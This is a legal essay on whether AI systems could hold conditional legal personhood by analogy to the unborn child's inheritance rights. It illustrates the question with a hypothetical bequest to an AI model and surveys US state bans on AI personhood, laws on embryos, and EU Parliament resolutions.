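A newborn joins an existing class of persons, and nobody disputes that the newborn belongs to it. Alexander and colleagues argue that the law has two classes of persons and that an AI system could in principle be connected with either. Companies are "fictional" persons. The law creates them, gives them whatever rights suit public policy, and can dissolve them. Human beings are "non-fictional" persons, who exist whether or not the law acknowledges them. When a state acknowledges them, it gives them a legal identity, which brings rights, such as those to life and freedom from slavery, that the state cannot simply withdraw.

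Alexander and colleagues hold that fictional and non-fictional persons are mutually exclusive classes, so a fictional person can never be "upgraded" into a non-fictional one. They would leave today's AI systems as objects. They tentatively favour legal identity for a few future systems with sufficiently human-like capabilities, because they think the law would become incoherent if it kept treating such systems as objects. They do not assume that these systems would be sentient.

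If they are right, a conditional status for AI has to specify which class of persons the system is waiting to join. A legislature can create a new kind of company-like person whenever it finds one useful, so joining that class raises no deep problem, but the obvious precedent is then the preliminary company. The unborn child is the right precedent only if the system is to join the class that human beings belong to. People disagree about whether any AI system belongs there, and the nasciturus rule cannot settle the question, because the rule presupposes that the child will be a person once born.

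The law once denied legal personhood to slaves and, in part, to women, and later extended it to both. Opponents of slavery argued that slaves were already persons and that the law was wrong to deny it, rather than asking for provisional rights until some later event. Advocates of legal identity for AI would need an equally direct argument.

The division into two classes may be too strict. Alexander and colleagues warn against hybrid categories and give slavery as their main example of the incoherence these cause. But the unborn child is also something of a hybrid, since German law gives it a natural person's right to inherit before it counts as a natural person, and inheritance law has long coped with this. The ban on upgrading also matters less than it seems, because a company or foundation could hold money for an AI system and hand it over if the law later recognised the system, without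 becoming a different kind of person itself.

### An illustration: 900,000 euros for a model

In a hypothetical case, an entrepreneur signs a deed that sets aside 900,000 euros for an AI model called Alma. If the law recognises Alma as a person within ten years, Alma receives the money. Otherwise, the money goes to a hospital. In the ninth year, the legislature passes a statute that allows AI systems to be recognised as persons. By then, Alma's operator has retired the original, and three firms are running altered copies, which the deed does not mention.

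Assume that all three copies meet the statute's requirements. Leaving interest aside, the result depends on what "Alma" means:

| Meaning of "Alma" | Who receives the money |
|---|---|
| Only the original model | The hospital receives €900,000 |
| The copy most like the original | That copy receives €900,000 |
| Every recognised copy, in equal shares | Each copy receives €300,000 |

The nasciturus rule doesn't help in choosing between these readings, because it depends on knowing which child was in the womb. Equal shares, which resemble the Roman solution for triplets, invite abuse. If a firm that controls one of the three copies makes nine more before the statute takes effect, it will control ten of the twelve copies and 750,000 of the 900,000 euros. Inheritance law suggests dividing by family line instead, so that the nine new copies share 300,000 euros with the copy they came from. This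 works only if someone has recorded which copy came from which.

If the law recognises the copies one at a time, the Roman practice of holding money in reserve would let the first copy take 300,000 euros while the other 600,000 stay in reserve until the ten years are over. The deed should specify whether a failed copy's share goes to the other copies or to the hospital.

In the meantime, a curator could look after the money, as one can for an unborn child. The curator could invest it and resist any attempt by the entrepreneur to take it back. The curator would find it much harder to decide whether to object when the operator retired the original, because they would have to know whether this destroyed Alma or she continued in the copies. The operator should not be the curator, since it may profit from altering and retiring the model.

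If ten years pass without recognition, the hospital receives the 900,000 euros, and later recognition would not change that. As with a stillborn child, Alma counts as never having had a claim, so nobody has to work out who inherits from Alma. The main difference from a stillbirth is that the hospital has waited ten years rather than a few months.

The entrepreneur could achieve nearly all of this by creating a foundation with a human board. The foundation would own the money from the start, so there would be no question about who owned it during the ten years. Its charter could define "Alma" and instruct the board to pay for storing the original weights and to pay any copy that the law later recognised. That copy would already be a person when it received the money, so the payment would be an ordinary gift. The foundation could preserve Alma without Alma having any rights, just as a foundation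 could preserve Kurki's manuscript. The entrepreneur could also create the foundation by will, under the Polish two-year rule.

The foundation would not give Alma a claim of its own. If the board neglected its task, other people might be able to intervene, but Alma could not. This could be a serious loss to a model able to suffer, though not to a manuscript. But the model's capacity to suffer would then be a better argument for giving it rights than any resemblance to an unborn child.

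## How do lawmakers treat the unborn and AI systems today?

Lawmakers have mostly moved toward legal recognition for the unborn and away from it for AI systems. Idaho and Utah, the first American states to bar legal personhood for AI, also protect embryos and fetuses in their homicide laws. The European Parliament suggested a legal status for robots in 2017 but decided in 2020 that none was needed.

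### American bans on AI personhood

Idaho passed the first ban on AI personhood in 2022. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) reconstructs the debates from committee and floor recordings. The sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, first proposed to deny personhood to "animals", which would have included human beings. Within a week she changed the wording to "nonhuman animals" and added a clause protecting corporations. The statute also denies personhood to AI, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". When a colleague asked whether anyone in Idaho was seeking personhood for such things, Nichols said no and called the bill "proactive". Her example involving machines was a planned brothel in Texas whose robots, she said, were about to receive workers' rights.

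The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), which took effect on 1 May 2024, forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in eleven kinds of thing, including AI, plants, weather and astronomical objects. The ban applies to courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature itself. Because the legislature can repeal its own statutes, the ban mainly constrains the other bodies.

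It is less clear whether Utah has also ruled out partial legal capacity of the kind Gruber and Schirmer propose. The statute defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or other person. If that means the whole set, a court could still recognise a single right in an AI system, but if it means any of them, the statute bars even a narrow capacity to make contracts. Senator Michael Kennedy's reply to the bill's opponents during the debate favours the first reading, because he suggested that the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake substantive rights without making it a person.

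In January 2025 Joel Ban and the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights organisation, sued to have the law struck down as vague and unconstitutional (Nonhuman Rights Project, *Complaint for Declaratory Relief*, 2025). Their main argument, as Davis explains in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*, is that the legislature may not dictate legal conclusions to current or future judges, whose task is to develop the common law. The State of Utah (2025) replied that the plaintiffs had no standing and that the question was political. In May 2025 the trial court dismissed the case as unsuitable for a court to decide, without ruling on whether the ban is constitutional.

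Other states have followed. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine that had introduced or enacted such laws by June 2026. Its count includes North Dakota, but Liebman points out that legislators there removed the ban and passed only a general definition of "person". It also lists Tennessee's bill as pending, although FastDemocracy records that the bill became law in April. In September, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported a further proposal from Democratic representative Adrielle Camuel.

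| State | Provision on AI | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | No personhood | In force since July 2022 |
| North Dakota | General definition of "person", no express ban | Enacted 2023 |
| Utah | No government body may grant or recognise legal personhood | In force since May 2024 |
| Tennessee | "Person" in the state code excludes AI, software and machines | Enacted April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | No personhood | Passed the House 94–2, March 2026 |
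| Ohio | No personhood; AI declared non-sentient | Pending, June 2026 |
| Missouri | AI declared non-sentient | Pending, June 2026 |
| South Carolina, Washington | Utah's list of eleven exclusions | Pending, June 2026 |
| Kentucky | AI not a person and no shield from criminal liability | Proposed September 2026 |

The Oklahoma bill may have gone no further. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported in June that nearly all of the state's attempts to regulate AI had failed to advance.

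AI was a secondary concern in Idaho and Utah. In Idaho, Nichols said the agriculture industry had brought her the issue because it feared personhood for farm animals. Utah's sponsor, Representative Walt Brooks, spoke of a Brazilian river, an elephant in the Bronx Zoo and dairy cows. Newer bills are more often about AI itself. Representative Cody Maynard, quoted in Oklahoma Voice's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and he also wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their software. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites robots appointed as chief executives and chatbots running for office.

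Liebman connects the Idaho and Utah laws with a conservative religious outlook, and the votes there split largely along party lines. That explanation fits the AI-only measures less well. Tennessee's House passed its measure 93 to 2, and a Democrat sponsored Kentucky's. The worry that a company could avoid responsibility by blaming its software is not especially conservative, and it also led some European scholars to propose legal capacity for AI.

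### Laws on embryos and fetuses

In 2022 the US Supreme Court ended the federal constitutional right to abortion. Liebman cites a count of thirty-six bills since then to establish legal personhood for fetuses. At least six of the bills have passed.

*Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025, *California Law Review Online*) lists provisions on the unborn in Idaho and Utah law. Idaho's definition of murder includes killing a human embryo or fetus, and its abortion statute covers the unborn from fertilisation. In Utah, homicide includes causing the death of an unborn child at any stage of development, and a declaration of public policy refers to the right to life of "unborn persons".

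These provisions concern homicide, abortion and the right to life rather than legal status in general, so Kalantry's description of them as laws declaring that embryos are people is a little too strong. She herself notes that an Idaho proposal would go further and grant full personhood from conception.

The existing homicide statutes differ from the nasciturus rule because they can apply even if the child is never born. If an attacker injures a pregnant woman and her unborn child dies, he may be guilty of killing the child, though the same child would inherit nothing under the German and Swiss provisions. Inheritance can be settled after the birth, but a homicide law that required live birth would not cover the deaths before birth that it was written to punish.

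Full personhood from conception would change inheritance too, unless the legislature made an exception. In the earlier example of a 240,000-euro German estate, a second child who was already a full person when the father died would inherit 120,000 euros at once. If that child then died in the womb, the money would pass to its heirs, and the living child would receive a total of 180,000 euros instead of 240,000. The nasciturus rule avoids this result by making the inheritance conditional on live birth.

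Some supporters of personhood from conception think birth is the wrong place to draw the line. An essay in Public Discourse imagines Charlie, a five-year-old who developed entirely in an artificial womb and, strictly speaking, was never born. If Charlie is a person, the essay argues, birth cannot have made him one, and the only coherent starting point is conception. The example exposes a problem with definitions of birth such as Germany's, which requires the child to leave the mother's body, but a legislature could count removal from an artificial womb as birth. For inheritance, the line only has to mark when there is clearly a living child to receive the property, not when moral worth begins.

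A Tennessee bill introduced in February 2025 originally covered both the unborn and AI. It defined "human being" to include the unborn from fertilisation to full gestation (LegiList, *SB 837*), and the same set of definitions excluded AI, software and machines from "life" (LegiPlex). On 6 April 2026 the state Senate replaced these definitions with a single clause excluding AI from "person", which became law. So Tennessee's AI exclusion does not depend on any view about embryos.

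### Is it coherent to protect embryos and exclude AI?

Kalantry thinks Idaho and Utah have no consistent basis for how they treat the unborn and AI systems. She read the legislative history, emailed Nichols, who is now a state senator, and interviewed Brooks in April 2025. Brooks thought AI might eventually show human-like features but said that "basic principles suggest they are not people". When she asked whether embryos were people, he answered that "pre-birth entities are persons". Nichols's office replied that natural rights come from human dignity and the Creator, and that AI personhood would cause confusion by giving machines the same standing as humans or corporations.

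Kalantry concludes that legislators in both states use genetics as the test of personhood. They treat all genetic human beings, and only them, as persons, which includes embryos and excludes AI systems. She objects that corporations also fail this test, yet both states recognise them as persons and took care to preserve their status. She sees this as arbitrary and warns that inconsistent reasons erode trust in legislatures.

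Her evidence about what two legislatures believed is thin because it relies heavily on the sponsors, and other members may have voted for different reasons. Her reconstruction also shows no contradiction in treating embryos and AI differently. She opens with the argument that if an embryo's potential to become a person is enough, AI's potential should be enough too, but neither sponsor relied on potential. The test of human genetics, sound or not, separates the two cases, so the inconsistency appears only when corporations are included in the comparison.

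A legislature can repair this reasoning by saying that human beings are persons because they are human, and that corporations are persons because it is useful to treat them that way. It then needs a separate reason to refuse AI the second kind of personhood, such as the concern about liability. Alexander and colleagues draw a similar division into two classes. Brooks instead told a Senate committee that his bill identified personhood with being human, adding, "And that's it."

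Ehrett (2026) defends the human criterion more fully in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, an American research organisation. He argues that rights such as free speech traditionally belonged to human beings because of their nature. He fears that using cognitive ability as the test instead would make people with intellectual disabilities seem lesser persons. He endorses the law professor Richard Cupp's view that personhood rests on "being part of the human community", in which the ability to accept legal duties is the norm. On this view, an AI system is outside that community however well it performs, while a baby is part of it even though it cannot yet accept any duties.

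Ehrett also addresses corporations, whose broad modern rights he regards as a departure from older practice, in which a business corporation had only the powers its charter gave it. This view makes his position more consistent than the statutes, but it requires him to criticise a good deal of current American law.

However, he does not discuss embryo personhood, and he cites Kalantry only on liability. His argument could be extended to embryos, since they are human too, but it would not show when membership of the human community begins. Someone could accept the whole argument and still think that membership begins at birth. The German code excludes AI from the class of natural persons as firmly as Idaho does, but it makes a human being's legal capacity begin at birth.

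Kalantry agrees that AI should not be a legal person now. She prefers Jessica Berg's theory, under which a natural person must be biologically human and born alive. Anything else can be a "juridical" person if it has morally relevant interests, such as an interest in not suffering, or if its personhood benefits people and society. Corporations qualify because they benefit society, and late-term fetuses that can feel pain might qualify, but embryos do not. Kalantry thinks today's AI has no interests of its own, and that if it were a person, the people it harmed would have to sue a system that held only the money its developers had given it. Her conclusion could change if AI became able to suffer, but the genetic test would exclude AI even then.

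### The European Union

The European Parliament's February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics came out of the debate about liability. In the passage Ehrett quotes, the Parliament raised the possibility that the most sophisticated autonomous robots could in the long run become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". It asked the European Commission to study this option along with others, including compulsory insurance and compensation funds. The resolution gave robots no legal status, and a group of experts soon objected in an open letter that legal personality for robots was inappropriate under any model.

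In October 2020 the Parliament took the opposite view. Its resolution on civil liability for AI stated that giving AI systems legal personality was unnecessary, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It recommended strict liability for the operators of high-risk systems, backed by compulsory insurance. The same day, the Parliament also rejected legal personality for AI in a resolution on intellectual property, partly because of the effect on incentives for human creators.

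The Parliament thus ended up close to Auer's view that the law can allocate responsibility without creating a new legal subject. The 2017 proposal and its rejection had little to do with the unborn, and the proposal did not make the status depend on a later event comparable to birth. National codes still govern the position of the unborn in inheritance.

### Conditional status

No jurisdiction is known to have given an AI system a conditional legal status. Liebman, writing in April 2026, found no court or jurisdiction that had recognised AI personhood, with one doubtful exception. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted citizenship to a humanoid robot called Sophia. The government never released any documents to confirm this, and Liebman thinks it was probably a publicity stunt. Even if the grant was real, it was unconditional.

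*The Regulatory Review* criticizes the American bans on AI personhood because none has an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing new evidence. It cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. It suggests letting the bans lapse after ten years unless renewed, or requiring legislators to reconsider the question after a finding by a body such as the National Academies.

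Such a trigger would make the law respond to a future event, but only by starting a debate. An AI system would gain no rights in the meantime and none retroactively, whereas an unborn child's inheritance is kept for it until birth. A legislator who thinks AI personhood is absurd could still vote for the trigger, so it is a more realistic proposal than conditional personhood.

The bans would also affect private arrangements like the deed for Alma, the AI model that was to receive 900,000 euros if the law recognised it as a person within ten years. If Utah law governed the deed and the ban stayed in force, the condition could not be met and the hospital would receive the money. The alternative, a foundation, would still work if it were set up as a nonprofit corporation, because Utah's ban does not cover corporations.
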